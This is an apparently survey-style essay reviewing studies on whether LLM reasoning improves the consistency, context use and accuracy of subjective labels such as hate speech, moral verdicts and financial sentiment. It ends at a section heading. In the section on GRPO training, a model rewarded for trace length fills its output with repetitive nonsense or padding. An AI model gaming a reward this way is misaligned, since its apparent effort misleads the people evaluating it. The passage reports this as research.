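If a model calls a random 5% of posts offensive each time, two runs will still agree on about 90% of posts. Most studies therefore report a chance-corrected score such as kappa or alpha, but the correction makes scores hard to compare across datasets. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models labelled the structure of arguments, and alpha was lower for kinds of text in which one label dominated, even though raw agreement was highest there.

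*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) had models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Other studies have repeated tasks that also depend on interpretation. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (Smith, Ho and Laux, 2026) asked models whether a song's narrator has self-esteem or self-control and seeks belonging or recognition. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) had them look for biased patterns of thinking, such as all-or-nothing thinking, in messages to therapists. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) had them divide Sumerian myths into passages and label each passage's role in the story. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) asked a more factual question, whether summaries were consistent with news articles.

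| Study | Models | Runs | Kappa or alpha | Tests reasoning against none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reiter and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 | 3 | Median 0.91 | No, direct answers only |
| Smith and colleagues | Five from 2024–25, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 0.47–0.83 | No, the models differ in other ways |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 5 | 0.52–0.78 | No |
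| Shvets | Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max | 10 | 0.50–0.85 | No, reasoning only |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 70B, a DeepSeek-R1 distill, Qwen3-32B | 3 | 0.33–0.79 | Yes, by adding a step-by-step instruction |

Direct answers can be very repeatable even at a temperature of 1, the setting Reiter and colleagues used. A model that gives one label a 98% probability will give the same label in two runs 96% of the time. GPT-5.4 averaged a kappa of 0.93, so reasoning could have improved it only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, averaged only 0.46.

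In the song study, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest kappas when all four judgements had to match, at 0.61 and 0.59. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close behind at 0.58, and each model's kappa comes from a different set of songs because many files were missing. Kappa depended at least as much on what the models were judging, ranging from 0.72 to 0.83 for self-esteem and from 0.47 to 0.68 for seeking recognition.

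Shvets compared the models with a human expert, whose labels had kappas of 0.17 to 0.29 across readings of the same myth. The expert had designed the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the changes. However, the expert reread texts after gaps of five weeks to ten months, while the models' runs were close together. A person can learn or change their mind in that time, so low repeatability isn't always a fault.

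Haldar and Hockenmaier's study is the only one in the table that changed the reasoning while keeping the model the same. Llama 3.1's alpha was 0.32 when it was told to think step by step and 0.33 when it wasn't. The two reasoning models scored higher, at 0.63 and 0.79, but they differed from Llama in much more than reasoning. The instruction made little difference to them either. Llama was the most consistent of the three at rating the fluency of a summary, which is more a matter of taste.

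### Turning the reasoning up and down

Some newer models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, which allows a cleaner test. A study in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) had GPT-5 rate the same ideas repeatedly for qualities such as novelty and workability. Average agreement between its ratings was highest at minimal effort, at over 60%, and considerably lower at medium and high effort.

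That result comes from one model giving numerical scores. A small shift in judgment can move a rating from 6 to 7 but usually won't turn "offensive" into "not offensive", so longer reasoning might reduce consistency less when there are only two labels.

Madur tested yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral scenarios, running five models three times each with thinking on and off. Depending on the model and mode, the verdict varied between runs on zero to seven scenarios. Madur gives a single range for both modes, so it isn't clear whether thinking made the verdicts steadier. Turning thinking on changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. These changes are about as large as the variation between reruns in the same mode. The models also differed greatly in how much they reasoned, with Claude averaging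 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen3.5 averaging 2,639.

Over all 100 scenarios, the five models agreed about as much with thinking as without it (an alpha of 0.79 with thinking and 0.78 without). On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without thinking, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with it. But Madur picked those scenarios because the models disagreed in one set of runs, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat on a rerun anyway.

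Results are quite different for questions with a right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people and measured how often a model correctly answered every repeat and close variant of a question. More reasoning effort raised this rate from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 63.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Even at low effort, the models nearly always answered correctly at least once, so extra reasoning mainly prevented occasional mistakes.

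One plausible explanation is that different traces tend to reach the same answer when the model can check its reasoning against facts. A model that miscounts the objects in a question can recount them and correct its answer. But a hostile reading and a friendly reading of a tweet can both be coherent, and more reasoning may only make each one more convincing.

If most of the variation lies between traces, giving the traces a fixed structure might help. Lee and Park (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, using 26 models and decisions that students might face, written in Korean. Before choosing, the model had to sort the information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals. Repeated answers became more alike in 17 of 19 comparisons for older models and all 12 for newer ones. The rate at which the newer models reversed a decision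 after seeing their own earlier answer also fell, from 0.385 to 0.069.

When Lee and Park fixed the sorted information and reran only the decision, the models almost always made the same decision again. Most of the instability therefore arose while the models were sorting the information, much as the trace decides the label in the worked example. About 45% of the gain in similarity came from having any structure, and the other 55% from these particular categories. They measured only consistency, so the decisions may not have been any better. Sorting a tweet this way could make a model consistently treat an assumption about the writer's intent as a fact.

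### When the order or wording changes

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses, then swapped the order of the responses. This tests stability rather than repeatability. The 4-billion-parameter model's choices were consistent 91.3% of the time with thinking on, compared with 83.4% with thinking off.

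| Type of comparison | Consistent without thinking | Consistent with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Difficult chat | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 96.4% |

Nearly two thirds of the average gain came from the reasoning category, which is the furthest from offensiveness. The gain on safety, the closest category, was 4.5 percentage points. Some of the inconsistency may have been run-to-run variation, since the models answered with some randomness in both modes and the reported scores don't separate this variation from the effect of order.

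Thinking also made the model more consistent, on average, when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, a demographic identity or a claim about which response most people preferred. For safety, a written rubric improved accuracy more than thinking did. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the better response 84.2% of the time with neither, 87.7% with thinking alone and 95.3% with the rubric alone. Thinking barely changed the 1.7-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy, but the rubric raised it from 71.6% to 84.5%.

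A newer paper, *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), found that raising Claude Opus 5's effort setting didn't change how often its choice followed the position of the answers. This hardly settles whether reasoning makes labels more consistent, because Claude used its thinking on only 24 of 720 prompts at high effort and on about a fifth at the highest setting.

The evidence on rewording is thin too. Madur worded each of ten scenarios in two equivalent ways. With thinking on, Claude and DeepSeek each gave matching verdicts on nine pairs, down from ten, and the other three models' counts didn't change. A difference of one pair is far too small to show that thinking hurts. In another ten scenarios, Madur varied details such as race, nationality and occupation. With thinking on, the number of scenarios in which these details changed the verdict fell from three to one for DeepSeek and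 from two to one for GPT-5.5.

Changing the format of a task can change a model's labels much more than rerunning the same prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum. Three runs of the same prompt disagreed on 4% to 13% of disputes, depending on the model. Minor edits to the story changed 7.5% of verdicts, but retelling it from another point of view changed 24.3%.

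They then changed the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict. Verdicts under different structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Agreement is probably higher for typical disputes, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of each verdict, which overrepresents the rare and more ambiguous ones. They also tested models with extended thinking, which did little to stabilise the verdicts.

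Reiter and colleagues found a similar gap for offensive language. They varied whether the model judged offensiveness or hate speech first, whether it saw one tweet or six, and whether it also gave a confidence score. Median kappa was 0.76 between these designs, compared with 0.91 between reruns. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. They didn't test whether reasoning would narrow that range.

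Rephrasing a question can also change a model's answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Haiku gave the same answers 97.5% of the time when researchers repeated identical prompts four weeks later. Rephrasing yes-or-no moral questions shifted its answers at least 18 times as much as repeating the prompts did.

### What voting over several runs can fix

With a majority vote over several runs, the label depends less on any one trace. In the worked example, two single runs agree 58% of the time, two separate five-run votes agree 73% of the time, and two separate 25-run votes agree 97% of the time.

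Voting improves accuracy only on posts that the model usually gets right. If the platform's rules permit the post in the example, a single run is wrong 70% of the time, but a 25-run vote is wrong 98% of the time. In the words of the essay-scoring study, repeating the runs "sharpens a biased estimate". A vote also hides how divided the runs were, while averaging them would preserve that information.

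Taking the majority of three runs raised the accuracy of Haldar and Hockenmaier's models modestly, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with a typical single run. They interpret the drops as a trade-off between repeatability and accuracy, but the drops were no larger than the usual variation between runs.

A stricter vote can make labels look reliable by discarding the difficult texts. Sharma and colleagues required a label to appear in at least four of five runs, and dropped any text that failed this test under either of two prompts. This removed 6% of the texts with GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5, but 25% with GPT-4o at 0.7. Pihulski and Kocoń excluded three-to-two votes, which raises the same concern.

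Voting over differently worded prompts can reduce the effect of wording on a model's labels, which rerunning one prompt can't do. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 versions of an instruction to classify questions by the type of answer they call for. With GPT-4o mini at a temperature of zero, accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the wording. Voting over ten prompts cut the spread in agreement by about 90% and raised accuracy by about 9%. Some of the drop in spread may come from overlap between the sets of prompts, because two random sets of ten from the same 20 share five on average. This voting also takes ten times as many model calls as a single prompt.

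Labels need to be somewhat repeatable, because random variation limits how closely they can correlate with anything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a test whose repeated scores correlate at 0.40. Its correlation with even a perfect standard can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. Reducing the noise raises that limit but doesn't ensure that the labels measure what they are meant to measure.

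*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven models that evaluate text. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. They often failed to respond when a claim became more strongly worded. A model that misses the difference between "some of them are criminals" and "they are all criminals" could give both posts the same label on every run.

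Labels that repeat across runs can also depend on which group a sentence targets. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four models on hateful sentences in which only the targeted group changed. Their overall accuracy was above 95%, with hateful and harmless posts weighted equally. But swapping the group reversed the label for 10.5% of the sentence templates with Hy4, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. If a model misses hatred of one group in every run, a vote over those runs will miss it too.

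## Does reasoning make a model pay more attention to context?

A human moderator can check a post against the platform's rules, past decisions and the rest of the conversation. A model can use this context only if the prompt contains it. Reasoning might help by making the model compare the post with that context before it answers, but it could also make the model focus on a swear word that is irrelevant to the label.

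To use context well, a model should keep its label the same when an irrelevant detail changes, and often change it when a relevant one does, such as who wrote a slur. A model that changes its label in both cases is sensitive to context but doesn't use it well.

Large reasoning models responded to political personas more than other models did, though it's unclear why. The evidence on other kinds of context is less favourable to reasoning. In the most detailed comparison, asking for reasoning mainly changed how often models flagged posts, rather than improving their ability to identify which details mattered.

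### Worked examples

A prompt can include worked examples, which are texts with the labels people gave them. These examples can show the model how a particular dataset uses a label like "anger". In chain-of-thought prompting, each example also includes reasoning that leads to its label.

*Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn from such examples. One task used GoEmotions, with its emotions merged into seven groups. In the other, models identified which of six moral values, such as care, loyalty and authority, a text invokes. The six models tested came from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT families. The newest was GPT-4o mini, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

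An expert wrote the reasoning for the prompt's examples. The researchers then made three altered versions of the prompt: one gave each text another example's reasoning, one gave it another example's labels, and one shuffled both independently. In the fully shuffled version, a comment about a lost dog might carry the label "admiration" and reasoning about an unfair referee. In correct examples, the text x, label y and reasoning r come from the joint distribution p(x, y, r). Full shuffling replaces this with p(x)p(y)p(r), which keeps each part realistic but removes any connection between them.

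In the larger models, the predictions made from correct examples were closer to those made from fully shuffled examples than to the human labels. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that these models have "reasoning priors", habits of reasoning about emotion and morality that the examples barely change.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Two sets of predictions from one model share its tendencies and mistakes, so they would tend to resemble each other even if the model had learned something from the examples. The researchers also tried a second expert's reasoning for the same examples, which gives a better benchmark. In the weaker models, shuffling the reasoning changed the predictions more than switching experts did, so those models were using it to some extent. Shuffling only the labels made little difference.

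Adding reasoning didn't improve performance on the moral task. On the emotion task, it helped the smallest model a lot but barely helped the best models. But each test set had only 100 texts, so an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

The two experts also rated whether each trace described the text plausibly and whether the label followed from the trace, but not whether the trace or the label was correct.

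| Model | Examples in the prompt | Task | Plausible trace | Label follows from trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | correct | morality | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | correct | emotions | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | fully shuffled | morality | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | fully shuffled | emotions | 89% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B | correct | morality | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | correct | emotions | 90% | 98% |

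At least 80% of GPT-4o mini's traces were plausible even when the examples were nonsensical, so a plausible trace is no evidence that the model used the examples. The models also routinely missed sarcasm while reasoning plausibly from the literal meaning.

Part of the problem may be that majority labels can contradict one another, because different people labelled different texts. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving models the labels of one annotator at a time. Without reasoning, the models matched most individual annotators better than they matched the majority label. With reasoning, they again matched the majority label poorly on the moral task, but the results for emotions were mixed and came from fewer runs. Reasoning didn't improve on plain examples here either. The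 researchers conclude that majority voting explains only part of the gap between these models and a small classifier trained on the task.

Newer models do respond to examples, though not always sensibly. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked models to apply the rules of the social network Bluesky to 4,000 posts that the researchers had labelled by hand. Most models did better with ten typical examples of each violation than with short definitions alone.

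The ten models tested, some of which reason, wrongly flagged 28.7% of harmless posts in a random sample when they saw the ten examples most similar to the post, compared with 13.6% when they saw typical examples. This happened even though the similar examples should have provided more relevant context. In many of the extra errors, the models called harmless posts rude, possibly because the harmless examples all came from organisations such as news outlets and universities. An ordinary person's joke may look more like the rule-breaking examples than like a university's announcement.

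### Written policies

Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of Bluesky's policy the models saw. The shortest version had 242 words of label definitions. The others added a 1,574-word rationale, 1,198 words of detailed rules, or both.

Two reasoning models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, decided whether to flag each of 1,000 random posts under a policy written at different levels of detail. Gemma 4 made the same decision at every level for 95% of the posts, and Qwen3.5 did so for 96%. The level of detail still mattered, because each model changed its decision on 40 to 50 posts, and the researchers had judged only 27 of the 1,000 unsafe.

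With those few changes, the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25% across the models. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

The study doesn't show whether reasoning helped the models apply the rules, but there is a hint that clear rules can replace some reasoning. Adding the rationale to the detailed rules lengthened the prompt but cut the cost of running Gemini on all 4,000 posts from about $48 to $41, because Gemini reasoned less. Similarly, Jayarao and colleagues found that a written rubric improved small models' safety judgements more than thinking did.

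Models and people can still disagree about how to apply a detailed policy. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen3.5 called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases and agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. Both models had the same rules, and it isn't obvious that either ignored them.

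Models can also repeat a policy without applying it well. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this with reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship. They asked eight AI systems whether the slur in each of 300 posts was reclaimed or derogatory, then gave explicit definitions of both uses to the systems that could take instructions.

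Once the prompt included definitions, the explanations used many words from them. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*. The labels improved for four systems and got worse for two. Even with the definitions, only two systems beat the 59% accuracy they could have achieved by calling every post reclaimed.

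One of the four improvements came mostly from the model becoming more lenient overall. Google's ShieldGemma scores how likely a post is to break the rules, and its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers told it that reclaimed language was allowed. Its scores fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. None of the eight systems was a reasoning model, so we don't know whether a long reasoning trace would help a model apply a definition.

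The human labels in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) came from members of the groups that the slurs target. Even these annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, with alphas between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur, which limits how closely a model can agree with them.

### The surrounding conversation

A comment's meaning can depend on what came before it. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) presents a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages that keeps each comment in its thread. In a thread about Ukrainians who joined a Pride parade in Warsaw, one commenter contrasts a crime against humanity with "cultural imperialism". The comment doesn't mention Ukrainians, but annotators who had read the thread took it as a criticism of them.

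Three people labelled each of nearly 3,000 test comments. Their agreement on whether a comment might be toxic was moderate (average kappa 0.42). The researchers then examined 47 English comments where the annotators agreed there was a toxic implication but often described it differently. Many of the differing descriptions were compatible, and most of the rest were defensible readings.

GPT-4o, which also saw the threads, identified possibly toxic comments fairly well, with an F1 of 0.77 across the six languages, compared with 0.50 for guessing labels in proportion to their frequency. It had more trouble working out what the comments implied. For 23 of the 47 English comments, its description exactly or nearly matched at least one annotator's. It gave a different description for 10 and found no toxic implication in the other 14.

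These results show that the task is hard, but not whether reasoning helps. Schouten and colleagues didn't compare reasoning with direct answers or test GPT-4o without the thread. A better experiment would do both. If reasoning helps a model use the conversation, it should improve the labels more with the thread than without it.

There is more support for the idea that reasoning helps with implicit hate, where the hostility lies in a hint or stereotype. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought prompting significantly improves detection of such material, and gives the example "He's one of those people". A model that writes out what "those people" probably refers to makes the hidden claim explicit before choosing a label. It may also guess wrong, because without more context the phrase could refer to people with an annoying habit.

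*ToxiFrench* (2025) used a list of rhetorical strategies to shape the reasoning in its French training examples, so that the model would learn what to look for. The list includes coded language and hostility disguised as concern, and it distinguishes quoting a hateful remark with approval from quoting it without approval. Training on such reasoning is a bigger intervention than asking an ordinary model to think step by step, so success with one wouldn't show that the other works.

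### Swear words and slurs

A swear word can be a good reason to call a post offensive, since some readers object to swearing itself, but it's a poor reason to call a post hate speech, which attacks people because of characteristics such as race or religion. For example, "The fucking train is late again" contains profanity but doesn't attack anyone.

*Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, March 2026) used this difference to test whether models treat profanity as a sign of hate. The study, from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Its main dataset was the English part of HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate speech detectors. It also used REACT, which has posts in several other languages, labelled separately for hatefulness and profanity.

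The HateCheck posts were edited in three ways: by masking the profane word, by replacing it with a tag that showed only that profanity was there, or by adding a swear word to the end of a clean post. Masking the profanity in harmless posts sharply raised accuracy, often to nearly 100%, while adding profanity to clean, harmless posts caused large drops. The profanity didn't make these posts hateful, so the models were relying on an irrelevant cue. The results for hateful posts are harder to interpret, because masking a profane word can also remove some of the hate.

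According to the paper's introduction, chain-of-thought prompting often made the models more sensitive to profanity. The conclusion specifies that the prompting reduced errors from this sensitivity mainly in the larger models and could worsen them in the smaller ones. The REACT results in this table suggest a reason for this difference. They show the share of posts that each model labelled correctly without worked examples, first without reasoning and then with it, averaged over five groups of posts.

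| Model | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, with profanity | Harmless, with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 69% | 81% → 89% | 92% → 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% → 65% | 80% → 85% | 88% → 78% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% → 53% | 96% → 73% | 83% → 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% → 68% | 90% → 87% | 77% → 79% |

With reasoning, the two smaller models flagged more posts in all three columns, so they caught more hate but also wrongly flagged more harmless swearing. The two larger models flagged fewer posts in all three, so they made fewer mistakes on harmless swearing but missed more hate. No model became more accurate on both hateful posts without profanity and harmless posts with it, as it should have if reasoning had helped it look past the swear words to the meaning.

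The results with worked examples also count against the claim about implicit hate. When the prompt included examples, adding reasoning lowered accuracy on hateful posts without profanity by 8 to 16 percentage points in all four models. These figures don't directly contradict the survey, though, because hate without profanity can still be explicit, as in REACT's "There is no place for homosexuals in Namibia."

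The wording of the prompt may have caused some of these effects. It told the models to explain their reasoning in two or three short sentences and to check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful. A model that follows those instructions will pay attention to swear words even if reasoning alone would not make it do so. The researchers used the same prompt even for models with their own thinking mode, so the results provide little evidence about long reasoning traces. The test would be easy to repeat with a neutral prompt, and using current reasoning models would make it more informative.

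With slurs, the relevant context is often who is speaking. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) swapped different LGBTQ+ slurs into each of 109 tweets by non-binary users. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether the resulting posts would be harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and again if the author didn't.

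The researchers then gave language models the post alone, the post with its author's identity, or the post with the identity and chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning brought only limited improvement. The models did worst on posts whose wording suggested that the author belonged to the targeted group, with an F1 of 0.24 or lower. That wording should have made them less likely to label the posts harmful, but the slur still tended to decide the label.

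This design comes close to testing whether reasoning helps a model use relevant context, but it has no prompt that elicits reasoning without identifying the speaker. Even the limited improvement is therefore ambiguous. The models may have reasoned about who was speaking, or they may just have become less likely to flag anything, as the larger models did with profanity.

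## Does reasoning make the labels more accurate?

On posts containing profanity, reasoning changed how often models flagged posts without helping them tell hateful posts from harmless ones. This change can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the model had been flagging too much or too little. That may be why studies of accuracy disagree so much. Some small models become far more accurate after reasoning and others far less, while the accuracy of large models usually changes by only a few points.

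Since accuracy here is agreement with people's labels, a model can lose accuracy by giving a defensible answer that most annotators didn't choose.

### Four yes-or-no tasks at Netflix

The streaming company Netflix uses language models to check the output of its recommendation platform. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tested whether reasoning improves these checks. Each of the four tasks is a yes-or-no question:

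- Does a user's query break the sensitivity guidelines?
- Does a generated response comply with them?
- Does the text of the response answer the query well?
- Does the catalogue title in the response fit the query?

Human annotators had answered the same questions using the company's own written rules, and the researchers treated their answers as correct.

They tried three forms of prompt. The direct form asked only for the verdict, the "implicit" form asked for an explanation before the answer, and the "explicit" form asked for the reasoning and the answer in separate marked fields. They tested two unnamed proprietary models, a general-purpose model and a reasoning model that they ran at low and high effort. The table shows macro-F1, averaged over five runs.

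| Model and prompt | Query sensitivity | Response sensitivity | Response sensitivity, eight votes | Text quality | Title quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, direct | 0.901 | 0.622 | 0.690 | 0.892 | 0.513 |
| General model, implicit | 0.893 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 0.884 | 0.517 |
| General model, explicit | 0.887 | 0.619 | 0.574 | 0.876 | 0.520 |
| Reasoning model, low effort | 0.895 | 0.564 | 0.615 | 0.882 | 0.503 |
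| Reasoning model, high effort | 0.874 | 0.580 | 0.623 | 0.863 | 0.502 |

The general model did best without reasoning on three of the four tasks, but explicit reasoning lowered its scores there by only 0.003 to 0.016. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.01, but rerunning the same items doesn't show how much the scores would change with different items, and the paper doesn't give the size of its test sets. With 500 items split evenly between yes and no, the drop from 0.901 to 0.887 would amount to about seven extra mistakes. On title quality, every score is close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing on evenly split labels, so the small gain from reasoning there is little evidence that reasoning helps.

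Voting appears to have a larger effect. Taking the majority of eight runs raised the direct score from 0.622 to 0.690 but lowered the explicit score from 0.619 to 0.574. Dong and colleagues suggest that voting reinforces unhelpful reasoning, but that doesn't fit the reasoning model's results, which improved with voting by 0.051 at low effort and 0.043 at high effort. The direct gain is also odd. A single direct run already took the model's most likely label, and a majority of eight random draws should nearly always give the same label, so voting shouldn't have helped much. Eight votes can also tie, and the rule for breaking ties could matter on close cases.

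Reasoning raised scores in six of eight comparisons for the two small open models that the researchers tested. Mistral-7B improved on all four tasks, by 0.013 to 0.091. Qwen2.5-7B improved on query sensitivity (0.748 to 0.805) and text quality (0.458 to 0.512), got worse on response sensitivity (0.561 to 0.520) and barely changed on title quality (0.544 to 0.539). These results don't support the paper's broader claim that reasoning frequently makes such judgements worse.

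### Why training shortened the reasoning

The researchers then tried to improve the small models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. Their main method, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each item, each with its own trace. An answer gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of above-average answers and less likely to produce that of below-average ones.

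This reward depends only on the verdict, but it can still change the length of the trace. Suppose a model's short answers, of about 200 tokens, are right 80% of the time, and its long answers, of about 900 tokens, are right 75% of the time. Their average rewards are 0.80 and 0.75, so training pushes the model towards short answers. The model then writes fewer long answers and has fewer chances to learn how to write useful ones, so training keeps pushing it towards short answers. In mathematics, longer reasoning tends to be right more often, so the same kind of reward makes traces longer.

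Dong and colleagues call the shortening "reasoning collapse". Trace length dropped sharply after about 70 training steps. Qwen's traces fell from about 300 tokens to 170 on query sensitivity and from about 280 to 150 on title quality. "Collapse" is a strong word for these drops, but the reported lengths may understate the change because they come from the checkpoint with the best validation score, not the last one.

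Qwen's macro-F1 fell on query sensitivity (from 0.805 to 0.749), response sensitivity and title quality, but rose on text quality (from 0.512 to 0.558). Mistral improved on all four tasks. Two variants of the algorithm produced the same pattern.

Rewarding correct labels lowered macro-F1, possibly because the reward was based on plain accuracy. If most queries are harmless, answering "harmless" more often can increase the reward while lowering macro-F1. In that case, the shorter traces might not have caused the drop.

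The researchers tried three ways of keeping the traces long. When they rewarded length unconditionally, Qwen wrote repetitive nonsense up to the limit of 8,192 tokens and its macro-F1 on query sensitivity fell to 0.210. When they penalised traces shorter than 1,000 tokens, it padded them with coherent filler and scored 0.760. The third version paid a bonus for length only when the label was correct:

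Reward = 1 + 0.0002 × L, if the label is correct and L is below 1,000

Reward = 1, if the label is correct and L is 1,000 or more

Reward = 0, if the label is wrong

Here L is the length in tokens. In the example above, the short answers now score 0.80 × 1.04 = 0.83 on average and the long ones score 0.75 × 1.18 = 0.89, so training favours the long ones. The bonus is never more than 0.2, so it can't make up for a large drop in accuracy. If the long answers were right less than about 70% of the time, training would favour the short ones again.

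With this reward, Qwen wrote nearly 1,000 tokens per answer. Its score rose from 0.805 before training to 0.851 on query sensitivity, and from 0.539 to 0.572 on title quality. The padded traces were just as long but much less accurate, so length alone didn't produce the gain. The results don't include a Qwen model trained on the same labels to answer directly. The researchers say the model without reasoning improved faster during training, so direct answers could well have done better in that comparison.

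### 1,500 personas

Dong and colleagues also had their general-purpose model reason as each of 1,500 personas from a public role-play dataset. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best on one of the sensitivity tasks, and from about 0.33 to 0.65 on title quality. They conclude that much of the apparent error is a mismatch in reasoning style, and propose training a model to choose a suitable persona for each question.

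Picking the best of 1,500 personas after seeing their scores exaggerates how accurate that persona is. If all the personas were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, chance alone could put the best and worst scores more than 0.2 apart on a test of 200 items. The observed gap is 0.376, so some of it probably reflects true differences, but a fair estimate requires choosing the persona on one set of items and scoring it on another.

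It's also unclear whether the reasoning matters. The earlier experiments with political personas showed that a persona can change a model's label without a reasoning trace, and the Netflix experiment didn't include personas that answered directly. The paper doesn't specify which sensitivity task it used, either. If it was query sensitivity, the best persona did worse than the ordinary direct prompt, which scored 0.901.

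### Overthinking the financial news

Direct answers also did best in *Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025), a study of financial news. It compared GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 4,845 sentences. Five to eight people with financial knowledge had labelled the sentences positive, negative or neutral, based on how they expected the share price to react. Each model gave the label alone, after brief reasoning, after long reasoning, or before an explanation.

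GPT-4o matched the human labels best when it answered directly, with a macro-F1 of 0.776. Brief reasoning lowered its accuracy from 77.4% to 74.1% and GPT-4.1's from 76.5% to 67.2%. The reasoning model, o3-mini, had an accuracy of only 67.4% even when the prompt asked for the label alone.

Most of the extra mistakes were neutral sentences labeled positive. GPT-4.1 called 24% of the neutral sentences positive when it answered directly and 36% after brief reasoning. It also correctly labeled slightly more of the positive sentences after reasoning (90%, up from 85%), so reasoning seems to have made it call news positive on weaker evidence. o3-mini called 43% of the neutral sentences positive even with the direct prompt. In one case, it inferred business growth just from a company's presence in a few US towns.

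Some of the disagreements with the human labels are reasonable. Annotators generally called even a 1% rise in sales positive, while longer traces sometimes led the model to answer "neutral" because so small a rise might not matter. Vamvourellis and Mehta concede that this reasoning is economically sound. The answer still counts as an error because they measured agreement with people's impressions, not with the change in share price.

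Part of the harm came from the wording or format of the prompt rather than from reasoning. On sentences where the annotators were unanimous, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.890 with the direct prompt, 0.830 with the label-first prompt and 0.776 with brief reasoning. GPT-4.1 writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the label can't have caused the drop from 0.890 to 0.830, which is about half of the total. GPT-4o, which also writes from left to right, shows the same pattern, with scores of 0.895, 0.865 and 0.841.

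Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that labels were less accurate when traces were longer. When they told o3-mini to reason at length, its macro-F1 was 0.850 on the 20% of sentences with the shortest outputs and 0.446 on the 20% with the longest. They take this as a sign of overthinking, but a model may write more about difficult sentences, which it would also get wrong with a shorter trace. Cutting the trace short on the same sentences would be a better test.

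### Do mathematical habits do the harm?

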